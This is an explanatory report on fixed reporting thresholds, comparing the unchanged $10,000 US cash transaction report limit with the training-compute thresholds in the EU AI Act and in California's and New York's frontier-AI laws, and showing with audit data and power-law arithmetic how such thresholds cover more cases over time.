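# Fixed reporting thresholds that cover more over time: the $10,000 cash report and AI training-compute limits

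## What are these thresholds, and how can an unchanged number cover more?

A reporting threshold is a number in a rule above which someone must tell a public body, or the public, what they are doing or what they have seen. Many thresholds are fixed, meaning they stay the same until someone amends the rule. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, a threshold that the US Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. Laws in the European Union and California, and from January 2027 in New York, also use fixed thresholds to place duties on companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in the two states.

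The $10,000 cash-report threshold and the AI training-compute limits stay fixed while the cash transactions and training runs they measure grow larger, so more transactions, models or developers fall under the reporting duty. A threshold's coverage is the number that fall under it, and coverage can rise substantially without anyone deciding that it should.

### Cash over $10,000

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in a regulation it finalized in 1972. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which authorized the reports, doesn't specify the figure. The Act called for reports that would be highly useful to law enforcement and left the details to the Treasury, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress.

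Banks, casinos and money services businesses file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer's cash in or cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Since 1987 an institution has had to combine smaller transactions toward that total if it knows they are by or for the same person. The report gives the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who brought or took the cash, identifies anyone on whose behalf that person was acting, and describes the transactions. The institution checks the person's identity and sends the form electronically to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which keeps it in a database. Police forces, federal agencies and financial regulators that have signed an access agreement can search the database.

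A currency transaction report (CTR) does not imply that anyone did anything wrong. Someone who sells a used car for $12,000 in cash and deposits the money will be the subject of one. Institutions file a separate form, the suspicious activity report (SAR), when a transaction looks like possible money laundering, tax evasion or another crime, whether or not it exceeds $10,000. Structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay below $10,000, calls for a SAR and is itself a federal crime. Deciding whether to file a SAR therefore takes judgment, while the decision to file a CTR depends mostly on the amount of cash. Institutions filed roughly 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023.

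### Training compute over 10^25 or 10^26

The AI laws count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines the term a little more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers." Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. People often confuse this total, which is like the distance on an odometer, with the speed of the chips.

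Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example. An NVIDIA A100, a data-center chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate a developer would need about 1,000 such chips running for a year to reach 10^25, and about 10,000 to reach 10^26. (Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they need more.)

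Which operations count toward the threshold is partly a choice. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long initial run, because fine-tuning a finished model then usually took around 1% as much compute and was often done many times by other companies. But the EU Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the two state laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it through later training.

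Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses training compute to presume that a model is risky. It concerns general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities," and the Act presumes that it has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption, but the provider has to show, from the model's capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

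These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 51.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The enacted text, reproduced in the public AI-law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." The number is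 part of the definition rather than a rebuttable presumption.

Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and has three main duties:

- to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
- to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
- to make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

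A second fixed threshold is based on revenue. Developers whose annual gross revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature took up in January 2026, and the amended act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats California's definition of a frontier model word for word, and the $500 million tier is the same. The duties are close to California's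 and in places stricter. Under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

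The 10^26 figure predates all of the state laws. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to notify the federal government when they were training or planning a model above 10^26 operations, to describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists its threshold as revoked, alongside the European one, which is still in force. The AI Diffusion Framework, a rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models above the same threshold. The department announced in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the framework, so neither measure lasted long enough for its threshold to become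 outdated.

### Why lawmakers choose a round, fixed number

A bank teller can apply a $10,000 threshold in seconds. A legislature cares about whether the cash came from a crime, or how much harm an AI model could do. If it tied duties directly to those questions, someone would have to answer them case by case, and the people concerned would dispute the answers.

Heim and Koessler make much the same case for compute. They accept that risk estimates or tests of a model's capabilities would track danger better, but risk and capabilities are much harder to measure, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training begins. The company that supplies the computers can confirm the figure without seeing proprietary details. Heim and Koessler therefore want the number used only as a first filter, to bring a model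 to the regulator's attention. The choice of safeguards would depend on closer study of the model.

Advance notice matters because some of the duties apply early. According to the EU Act's recitals, training a general-purpose model takes so much planning that a provider should know before training is finished that it will cross the threshold. Under California's SB 53, when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must likewise favor ones that let a developer find out early whether it is covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. A plain count of operations does well on all three criteria, so even the provision for revising the number favors replacing it with another number.

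Nobody has good grounds for choosing 1.3 × 10^26 over a round number like 10^26. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given level of compute: a low threshold covers harmless models, and a high one misses dangerous ones. They also think the exact method of counting compute matters little, since the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold counting error equals six months of growth.

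A fixed threshold is convenient because officials can apply it without judgment, but that also means they have no reason to notice when what it covers has changed, unless a separate provision requires someone to check.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that every cash transaction, or every training run, grows by the same factor g, while the threshold T stays put. Anything that used to be larger than T/g is now larger than T. Hence

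coverage at T after the growth = coverage at T/g before it.

This holds for any mix of large and small cases. The result is the same as if nothing had grown and the authorities had cut the threshold from T to T/g.

How many extra cases that means depends on how crowded the range just below the line is. In many collections of sizes, incomes and cities among them, large cases thin out in a regular way: the number above a size T falls off as T^(−a), for some positive number a. Write N(T) for the number of cases above T, and C for a constant. Then

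N(T) = C × T^(−a)

N(T/g) = C × (T/g)^(−a) = g^a × N(T)

and coverage has grown by a factor of g^a. The exponent a says how fast the cases thin out. With a = 1, half as many cases lie above $20,000 as above $10,000; with a = 2, a quarter as many.

In an invented town, banks see 100 cash transactions a year above $10,000, 200 above $5,000 and 400 above $2,500, so a = 1. Prices and wages then double, and nobody changes their habits. The 100 transactions that used to fall between $5,000 and $10,000 now fall between $10,000 and $20,000, so the banks file 200 reports instead of 100. After another doubling, they file 400. If the town had started with 400 transactions above $5,000 rather than 200 (a = 2), the first doubling would have raised the number of reports to 400.

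| Growth in size (g) | Coverage if a = 0.5 | Coverage if a = 1 | Coverage if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

When sizes grow at a steady rate, the number above a fixed threshold compounds. If a is 0.5 and training runs grow fourfold each year, the number of models above the threshold doubles annually. Ten models a year would become 20, then 40, then 80.

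Real cases do not all grow at the same rate, and the largest training runs may well grow faster than the rest. When only a few dozen models are above a threshold, one company's plans can noticeably change the count. The power law must also stop holding at some point, because coverage cannot keep growing once nearly every case is over the threshold, but the formula needs it to hold only between T/g and T. CTRs are counted per year, whereas a model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above the threshold permanently, so the total number of such models rises even in a year when training runs do not grow.

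### Three causes of wider coverage

*Money loses value.* This affects thresholds set in dollars, including the $500 million revenue test in the California and New York laws, but not compute thresholds, which count operations. GAO calculates that the $10,000 threshold of 1972, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. That makes g about 7.3, so the unchanged threshold in 2023 was equivalent to one of roughly $1,370 in 1972, an 86% fall in real value.

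*The regulated activity gets cheaper.* This happens with compute but has no close equivalent for cash. As chips improve, each dollar buys more operations. If the price of an operation halves and budgets stay the same, every training run doubles in size, and developers who could not afford to cross the threshold last year now can. Heim and Koessler expected this to bring in companies with fewer resources, for which the requirements would be a heavier burden. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." It added that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that additional legislation might be needed then. Falling prices can bring those companies under SB 53's basic duties without additional legislation.

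Earlier bills guarded against this with a cost floor. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its initial threshold at 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a similar $100 million condition in the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it. With such a floor, if the cost of 10^26 operations fell to $50 million, a developer would have to use more than 2 × 10^26 before the law applied. Neither law, as it now stands, has a cost floor. Their revenue test exempts smaller developers from the heavier duties, but not from transparency or incident reports.

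*People do more of it.* A town with 25% more residents of the same habits will produce about 25% more cash reports. The threshold's real value hasn't changed, and the new reports concern transactions as substantial as the old ones. Growth in the number of cases therefore differs from a cut in the threshold and is counted separately. If the number of cases grows by a factor h and their sizes grow by a factor g, coverage grows by h × g^a. Increases in scale, as when developers raise their budgets, count toward g. Suppose 50% more developers are training models, budgets have doubled and the price of an operation has halved. Then h is 1.5 and g is 4, and with a = 0.5 coverage triples. People can also do less of it, as when customers switch from cash to cards, and coverage then falls.

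Separating the causes matters both for choosing a remedy and for interpreting past filings. Adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation would undo the effect of inflation but not the effect of growth in cash business. CTR filings rose by about 62% between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, and GAO says only that inflation "may have contributed." Over the decades, Congress and the Treasury also extended the reporting duty to new kinds of institutions and asked for more information on each form. These were explicit decisions to widen the system, and none of the three causes accounts for them.

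### Who reports on whom

Banks report on their customers, while AI developers report on themselves. When coverage widens in the cash system, banks file more forms, and more private people have their names and taxpayer numbers in a database that police can search, though they may have done nothing suspicious. When coverage widens under SB 53, the newly covered company bears most of the burden because it has to write documents about its own product, many of them for publication.

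Bank customers and AI developers also have different ways of staying under their thresholds. A customer can split $12,000 into two deposits and lose only an hour, which is why splitting deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, had to be made a crime. Keeping a training run below 10^26 operations is lawful, but as Heim and Koessler point out, less compute generally means a less capable model, so a developer who limits compute to stay under the threshold usually gives up some capability.

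## What has the unchanged $10,000 line done to cash reporting?

American financial institutions filed 12.9 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal year 2023. Rising prices could alone account for all of that increase, and filings would probably have grown faster if people had not been moving away from cash. The value of the extra reports is less clear. Investigators open only a small share of them, yet most of the agencies that use them want the threshold to stay at $10,000.

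### Where the number came from

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation in 1972. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 contains no figure, though news reports sometimes date the threshold to that year. For example, Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, refers to "the 1970 threshold." Because the figure is in a regulation, the Treasury can change it without a vote in Congress, but successive administrations have left it at $10,000 for more than fifty years.

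Nobody seems to know why the Treasury picked $10,000. Officials at its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) told GAO that they had no record of the reasoning and could not tell whether anyone had done a formal analysis. They thought the number might go back to 1945, when the Treasury used the Trading with the Enemy Act to make financial institutions file monthly reports of currency transactions over $10,000, except those they judged legitimate. The 1945 notice doesn't explain the figure either. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1945 and 1972, so if the Treasury did copy the old number, the threshold had lost over half its real value before the modern system began.

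### What Congress and the Treasury added

While the threshold stayed at $10,000, Congress and the Treasury added to the reporting requirements. In 1987, the Treasury introduced a rule on combining a day's cash transactions to catch people who split their deposits. An institution now has to add up cash from different branches, ATMs and some armored-car deliveries, and track both the person who hands over the cash and the person or business that owns it.

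This rule has led some banks to collect data on transactions well below $10,000. A teller who takes $4,000 from a shop's employee in the morning cannot know whether the same employee will return with $7,000 in the afternoon. One large bank told GAO that it therefore records who is making each transaction of $500 or more, and another representative said that many banks do so for cash transactions of any size. Three other large banks interpret the rule differently and collect nothing extra below $10,000.

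In 1992 Congress authorized suspicious activity reports (SARs). Before that, a bank that suspected a crime ticked a box on the CTR or sent a referral form to its regulator. Because SARs told investigators directly about suspicious transactions of any kind, the Treasury could have cut back the CTR, but GAO found that it made only minimal changes.

Banks and credit unions filed about 84% of CTRs in fiscal year 2023. Casinos filed 10%, and money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, filed 4%, so extending the filing requirement to new kinds of institutions explains little of the total.

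Electronic filing, which became mandatory in April 2013, brought a longer form. The form now has 57 fields, some of which can hold up to 999 entries. FinCEN added optional fields for gender and industry code because investigators had said they would be useful for searches. Of the agencies GAO surveyed a decade later, about 60% rarely or never used the gender field, and about 75% rarely or never used the industry code field.

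Exemptions were supposed to reduce the number of CTRs. GAO's 1994 testimony to Congress, *Money Laundering*, estimated that 30% to 40% of CTRs recorded routine deposits by large businesses. Banks could already exempt some of these customers but mostly didn't, because they found the procedures confusing and worried about liability. Congress required the Treasury that year to exempt more customers, which it did in 1997 and 1998. Banks may now exempt other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the main stock exchanges and, subject to more conditions, other businesses that regularly handle cash.

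Banks remained reluctant to exempt customers. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008), which drew on a survey of 680 banks and credit unions, recommended cutting the paperwork, and from January 2009 FinCEN dropped several filing and renewal requirements. Yet in GAO's 2024 audit, representatives of large and regional banks said that exempting a customer generally takes more time, costs more and carries more compliance risk than filing the reports. An unlisted business is ineligible if more than half its revenue comes from activities such as money transmission, lotteries or vehicle sales, so a bank that wants to exempt a gas station with a lottery counter has to work out that share and keep checking it. Listed companies are simpler to exempt, but there are only about 6,000 of them, and nearly 11 million business customers appeared in CTRs in 2023.

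Inflation has lowered the real value of the national threshold by 86%, and FinCEN has also lowered the threshold by order in some places. In March 2025 it ordered certain money services businesses near the southwest border to report cash transactions above $200. It raised that figure to $1,000 in September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). The orders name the counties and ZIP codes where they apply.

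### How much of the growth is inflation?

The best evidence comes from GAO's December 2024 audit, which Congress requested in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. GAO obtained the dollar amounts of every CTR filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, so it could count how many would have exceeded a higher threshold. If the Treasury had raised the threshold with consumer prices since 1972, it would have been $57,348 in fiscal year 2014 and $73,445 in fiscal year 2023. (The figure of $72,880 for 2023 uses calendar-year prices.) Institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every fiscal year from 2014 to 2023. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut filings by 65% in 2023. These counts assume that customers would have made the same transactions under a different threshold.

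GAO concludes that filings rose partly because the Treasury never adjusted the threshold for inflation and partly because few customers qualify for exemptions. It doesn't estimate how much of the rise came from inflation, but its numbers make an estimate possible. If doubling the threshold removes 65% of reports, 35% remain, which gives the exponent a in the formula for how quickly large cases thin out:

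2^(−a) = 0.35, so a ≈ 1.5

Consumer prices rose by about 69% between 2002 and 2023, so g, the growth in the size of transactions, is 1.69. Inflation alone would then have multiplied filings by

1.69^1.5 ≈ 2.2

Inflation alone would have multiplied cash report filings by about 2.2, from 12.9 million to about 28 million. They actually reached 20.9 million, 1.62 times the starting number. Everything other than inflation must therefore have reduced filings by roughly a quarter (1.62 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.74), even though the US population grew by about 16%.

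The 2002 threshold of $10,000 was worth about $16,900 in 2023 money. By the same calculation, about 9.5 million of the reports filed in 2023 were for more than that amount, compared with 12.9 million reports above $10,000 in 2002. Cash transactions above the 2002 threshold, adjusted for inflation, therefore became less common over the two decades, while the total number of reports rose by 62%.

The gap between the rise in filings that inflation would have caused and the actual rise depends on the exponent a, which has not always been 1.5. In 1994 GAO estimated that a $20,000 threshold would halve the number of CTRs, which implies that a was then about 1. A FinCEN analysis in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that doubling the threshold in 2018 would have removed 65% of CTRs, the same share as in 2023. Exemptions introduced in 1997 and 1998 may explain some of the change, because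 they let banks stop reporting the deposits of large listed companies, which left a higher proportion of small transactions. If transactions in 2002 still followed the 1994 pattern, inflation would have raised filings to 21.8 million, slightly above the actual number. With either exponent, inflation is enough to account for the whole increase.

The power law is also only an approximation. Across all reports from 2014 to 2023, the exponent a is about 1.5 between $10,000 and $20,000 but falls to about 1.1 above $50,000, because very large cash transactions are more common than a single exponent would predict. This makes little difference to the comparison between 2002 and 2023, which needs only the range from $10,000 to $16,900, but it matters more for a large increase in the threshold. An exponent of 1.5 would predict that about 5% of reports exceed $72,880, but the true share is 7%.

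More than half of the growth in CTR filings since 2002 came in a short period around 2022. Institutions filed over 15 million CTRs in 2006 and about 15.4 million in 2014, so the total barely changed over eight years of inflation. GAO's and FinCEN's counts imply an average of about 16.3 million a year for 2019 to 2021. Filings then jumped to 20.6 million in 2022, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 21.5 million in 2025. Prices were about a tenth higher in 2022 than the average for the three years before, which would add some 16% to filings if a is 1.5, but filings actually rose 26%.

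Several things could have held filings down before then and let them rise afterwards. Customers had been replacing cash with cards, and GAO notes that the pandemic sped this up and may have reduced filings in fiscal year 2020. Part of the later jump may be a recovery from that. The simpler exemption rules probably lowered filings in 2009, according to a FinCEN study that GAO cites. Bank and credit union representatives told GAO that software, by contrast, had increased the number of reports, especially those that combine several transactions. Its vendors said that it detects and adds up transactions better than tellers do. The 1987 rule on combining transactions has probably caught more people as a result, though its text is much the same. Nobody has measured the size of each effect, and the estimate of 0.74 covers all of them together.

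### Who opens the reports

Investigators reach CTRs through a FinCEN search portal or, at a few large federal agencies, through internal systems that hold copies of the data. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used the portal to open or download 9.1 million of the 167.5 million CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or 5.4%, by the end of that period. Recent reports had been available for less time, but agencies had opened only 7.6% of the 2014 reports after nine years.

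Portal records leave out much of the use of CTRs. In fiscal year 2023, IRS Criminal Investigation, the criminal branch of the federal tax agency, recorded about 122,000 CTR accesses through the portal and nearly 3.6 million on its own system. GAO could combine portal and internal records only for that year, when agencies accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the ten years' reports, or less than 3%. The 5.4% figure covers ten years but leaves out the internal systems, while the figure under 3% includes most of those systems but covers only one year. The share that agencies eventually open on any system must be higher than 5.4%, but GAO lacked the data to calculate how much higher.

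An unchanged threshold mostly adds small transactions, so it matters whether small ones are less useful. GAO's portal data allow a rough test:

| Cash amount | CTRs filed, 2014–2023 | Share of all CTRs | Opened through the portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 107.0 million | 64% | 5.0% |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | 25.4 million | 15% | 5.4% |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | 16.7 million | 10% | 5.9% |
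| $50,000 to $72,880 | 6.5 million | 4% | 6.3% |
| Over $72,880 | 12.0 million | 7% | 8.5% |

Investigators are somewhat more likely to open a report on a larger sum, but reports on smaller sums are so numerous that they still make up most of those opened. Raising the threshold would therefore remove almost as large a share of the opened reports as of all reports. A $20,000 threshold would have removed 64% of all reports and 59% of the opened ones. A threshold that had kept up with inflation would have removed 93% of all reports and 89% of the opened ones.

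Other features of a report are better predictors of agency access than its dollar amount. In 2023, agencies accessed nearly 10% of recent currency transaction reports from money services businesses, compared with under 3% of those from banks and credit unions. The rate was about 1.5% for reports involving gas stations and 1.6% for restaurants and bars.

### Why access rates may mislead

Access counts are a poor measure of how useful CTRs are. The portal shows part of each CTR on a summary screen and logs an access only if the user opens or downloads the report, so an investigator can take an account number from the summary without being counted. If someone downloads a report and passes it to five colleagues, the portal logs one access. Officials at one agency also told GAO that finding no CTRs can be informative, since it may suggest that an institution is failing to report.

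Access counts can also overstate how much CTRs are used. IRS Criminal Investigation's system logs an access whenever someone loads a page containing information from a CTR, even if they never look at that information. Some customs officers reach CTRs through automated searches, and a portal user can download 5,000 reports at once. The clearest sign of this overstatement is in the reports that name more than 500 people or businesses. Investigators had opened 95% of these through the portal, although agencies told GAO that reports with many names are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches. These reports come up often in searches because they contain so many names.

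A more basic objection to judging CTRs by the share that anyone opens is that investigators mostly use the database like a telephone directory, to look up people who already interest them. Nobody would call a directory wasteful because its readers look up only a few of the entries, and nobody can know in advance which entries they will need. On this view, collecting the 95% of reports that go unopened is necessary to have the other 5% available. This is a good argument, but it would justify a threshold of $5,000 or $500 equally well. Choosing between thresholds requires comparing what the additional entries contribute with what they cost.

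### What a report costs

FinCEN estimates that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file. GAO used FinCEN's figure of $54.7 million for the system's annual cost to calculate an average of about $3.40 a report, or $3.70 after a 2024 update. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed found FinCEN's estimates reasonable. Others estimated their own costs at $10 to $81 a report, because they count the people who check the form as well as the teller who starts it. One said the branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes.

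At 2023 volumes, filing currency transaction reports would cost about $77 million a year at $3.70 a report, $209 million at $10 and $1.7 billion at $81. The highest figure is almost certainly too high as an average, because three large banks file nearly 30% of all reports, and institutions that file in automated batches spend much less on each report. GAO interviewed only 13 banks and credit unions, which it chose for variety, so their estimates cannot give an industry average either.

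Leaving the threshold unchanged accounts for only part of the cost of cash reporting. If the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation since 2002, institutions would not have had to file about 11.4 million of the 2023 reports. Those reports cost about $42 million at $3.70 each, or about $114 million at $10 each. Institutions might not save all of that under a higher threshold, because they would still have to add up each customer's cash during the day, but the representatives GAO interviewed described the manual work on each report as the heaviest part of the burden.

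That burden is heavier for small institutions. In a study of 11 banks and credit unions, GAO estimated that complying with the whole Bank Secrecy Act, with CTRs only one part of the expense, cost each of the three smallest about 2% of its operating expenses in 2018 and each of the three largest under 1%. Casinos often have to identify gamblers who are not registered players, sometimes by reviewing surveillance footage. Industry representatives said a single day's reports usually take 7 to 12 hours to review and assemble.

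The American Bankers Association argues that 20 million CTRs a year, one for every 16 Americans, take staff away from investigating real threats. It wants a threshold of at least $30,000, the figure in the House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). The per-person figure is a little misleading, since about 60% of CTRs involve a business and a busy shop can generate dozens in a year. The claim about diverted staff is plausible, but GAO's audit does not measure how many suspicious transactions banks miss because they are busy with CTRs.

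### Reports about avoiding reports

The threshold also generates a second kind of report, because an institution has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a customer seems to be structuring. Institutions filed about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, and more than 575,000 of them, roughly one in eight, described attempts to avoid a CTR.

Many law enforcement officials see the structuring that the $10,000 threshold provokes as one of the system's main benefits. Criminals who know about the threshold make smaller deposits to stay under it, and the pattern gives them away. Drug Enforcement Administration officials told GAO that most drug sellers do this and sometimes trigger a combined CTR or a SAR by accident. Agencies opened structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2022. In GAO's survey, about half of the agencies considered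 the structuring that CTRs provoke a very important part of the reports' usefulness.

Some people who split a deposit aren't hiding a crime. Bank and credit union representatives described customers who become uncomfortable when a teller asks for personal details, and who then cancel the transaction or break it into smaller ones. This can count as structuring, and the bank must then report the customer as suspicious and describe in writing what happened. As the threshold's real value falls, more people with ordinary reasons for holding cash come close enough to it to be reported this way.

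A higher threshold would not end structuring, because people would start splitting sums of $25,000 rather than $12,000. But someone with $15,000 in drug money could deposit it in one visit without triggering a CTR or looking suspicious. How much that matters depends on how much criminal cash arrives in sums between the old and new thresholds. CTR data cannot fully measure this, because it leaves out criminals who currently keep their deposits below $10,000.

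### Law enforcement's case for $10,000

From November 2023 to January 2024, GAO surveyed all 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies with direct access to CTRs, and 197 (60%) responded. It weighted the answers to represent the whole group, with margins of error of up to 8 percentage points. An estimated 96% had used CTRs since 2021, and 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions. Nearly half searched them as standard practice in every case.

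The agencies were almost as united in opposing a higher threshold. An estimated 76% said that raising it would harm their work, and 72% said the same about adjusting it for past inflation, to about $74,000. They were less opposed to adjusting it only for future inflation: 51% thought this would be harmful, and 36% thought it would have no effect. About half favored a lower threshold. When GAO asked whether reports above $50,000 were more useful than smaller ones, 72% saw no difference and 16% found the smaller ones more useful. This fits the modest differences in how often investigators open reports of different sizes.

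Officials said CTRs are useful because they can name the employee who carried a business's cash to the bank, a detail the bank's own records may lack, and because investigators can search them immediately. Getting the same information elsewhere often takes more time and effort. IRS Criminal Investigation uses CTRs to look for business owners who cash large checks and leave the income off their tax returns. It also told GAO that a project using CTRs to look for pandemic relief fraud had led to 40 investigations involving about $66 million.

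Officials at Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that works on smuggling and money laundering, said that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what the threshold was. A suspect cannot easily claim never to have heard of a number that has stayed the same for fifty years. That claim would be much more plausible if the threshold changed every year.

After seeing a draft of the audit, IRS Criminal Investigation disputed GAO's suggestion that the Treasury could raise the threshold without reducing the value of CTRs. It said a higher threshold would seriously damage its ability to carry out its mission. It also asked for better data on the burden on filers and more attention to the agencies' internal systems. GAO replied that the audit already included both, and added more about the agency's position. It also pointed out that it had recommended reducing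 unused reports and had named a higher threshold as only one way to do that.

The agency has since published figures to support its case. According to IRS (2026), 66.8% of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one CTR, and nearly half had one with a CTR under $20,000. The median amounts in the CTRs it used were between $12,000 and $12,543. By the power law, the median for all CTRs is around $16,000, so the reports used in tax and money-laundering cases seem to cluster near the threshold.

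These figures show how often subjects of investigations appear in CTRs, but not how many investigations would have failed without the reports. Some of the subjects with a report under $20,000 must also have had larger ones, which would still have been filed under a $20,000 threshold. CTRs also rarely start a case. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) attributes 11.7% of new investigations to a BSA report, and only 9.2% of those to a CTR, or about 1% of all new investigations. Most of the other investigations that began with a BSA report began with a SAR.

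Data from other agencies have the same limitation. FinCEN reports that in fiscal year 2025 the FBI could link 47.6% of active investigations in its organized crime and drug program, and 15.1% of those in its international terrorism program, to a SAR or a CTR. Those percentages do not separate CTRs from SARs. FinCEN also counted 63.9 million searches of its data that year, but a search usually covers every type of report. Only 13% of the agencies in GAO's survey kept records of how they used CTRs.

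The survey contains some evidence against the agencies' position. An estimated 90% said that they could have used SARs about matters other than structuring in place of CTRs, and 64% said that this would have been about as efficient. Yet 75% said that abolishing CTRs and relying on SARs would harm them. These answers are compatible if CTRs are convenient in most cases and essential in a few, or if agencies value the pressure that CTRs put on criminals more than the forms themselves. The agencies also get the reports for free, so they have little reason to give any up. Their opposition to a higher threshold is therefore better evidence that the reports have some value than that they are worth what banks and their customers pay.

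The two sides are closer on exemptions than on the threshold. IRS Criminal Investigation, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations told GAO they would support exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk, such as well-established restaurants and gas stations. These businesses are among the most common subjects of CTRs and the least likely to interest an investigator. Exempting them would reduce filings while leaving the threshold at $10,000 for everyone else, though judging by the last thirty years, banks will probably use an exemption only if it is easier than filing the report. FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation to reduce unused reports, through either exemptions or a change to the threshold, but GAO still lists it as open. Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) still describes the Treasury's review of the threshold, which was due in January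 2022, as part of ongoing work.

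## How many AI models does a fixed compute threshold catch, and how fast is that growing?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that about 165 models will be above that threshold by the end of 2028, and about 81 above 10^26. Nobody outside the companies knows the current number, because the leading developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate it.

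### What it costs to cross the threshold

Take a chip rated at 10^15 operations a second that achieves 40% of its rated speed in practice. It performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^25 operations needs

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

A developer with 10,000 such chips would finish the run in about a month. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost $14 million, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost $140 million.

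The chip in this example is close to NVIDIA's H100. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, and assumes that developers achieve between 20% and 60% of the rated speed. Across that range, the 10^25 run costs between $9 million and $28 million. Buying the chips costs a similar amount, at $1 to $2 per chip per hour before electricity and staff. This is based on Epoch's price of $24,000 to $48,000 for an H100, including its share of the servers and networking, and its assumption that hardware loses 36% of its value each year.

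Real costs seem to be in line with this. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At $14 million per 10^25 operations, that would cost about $50 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

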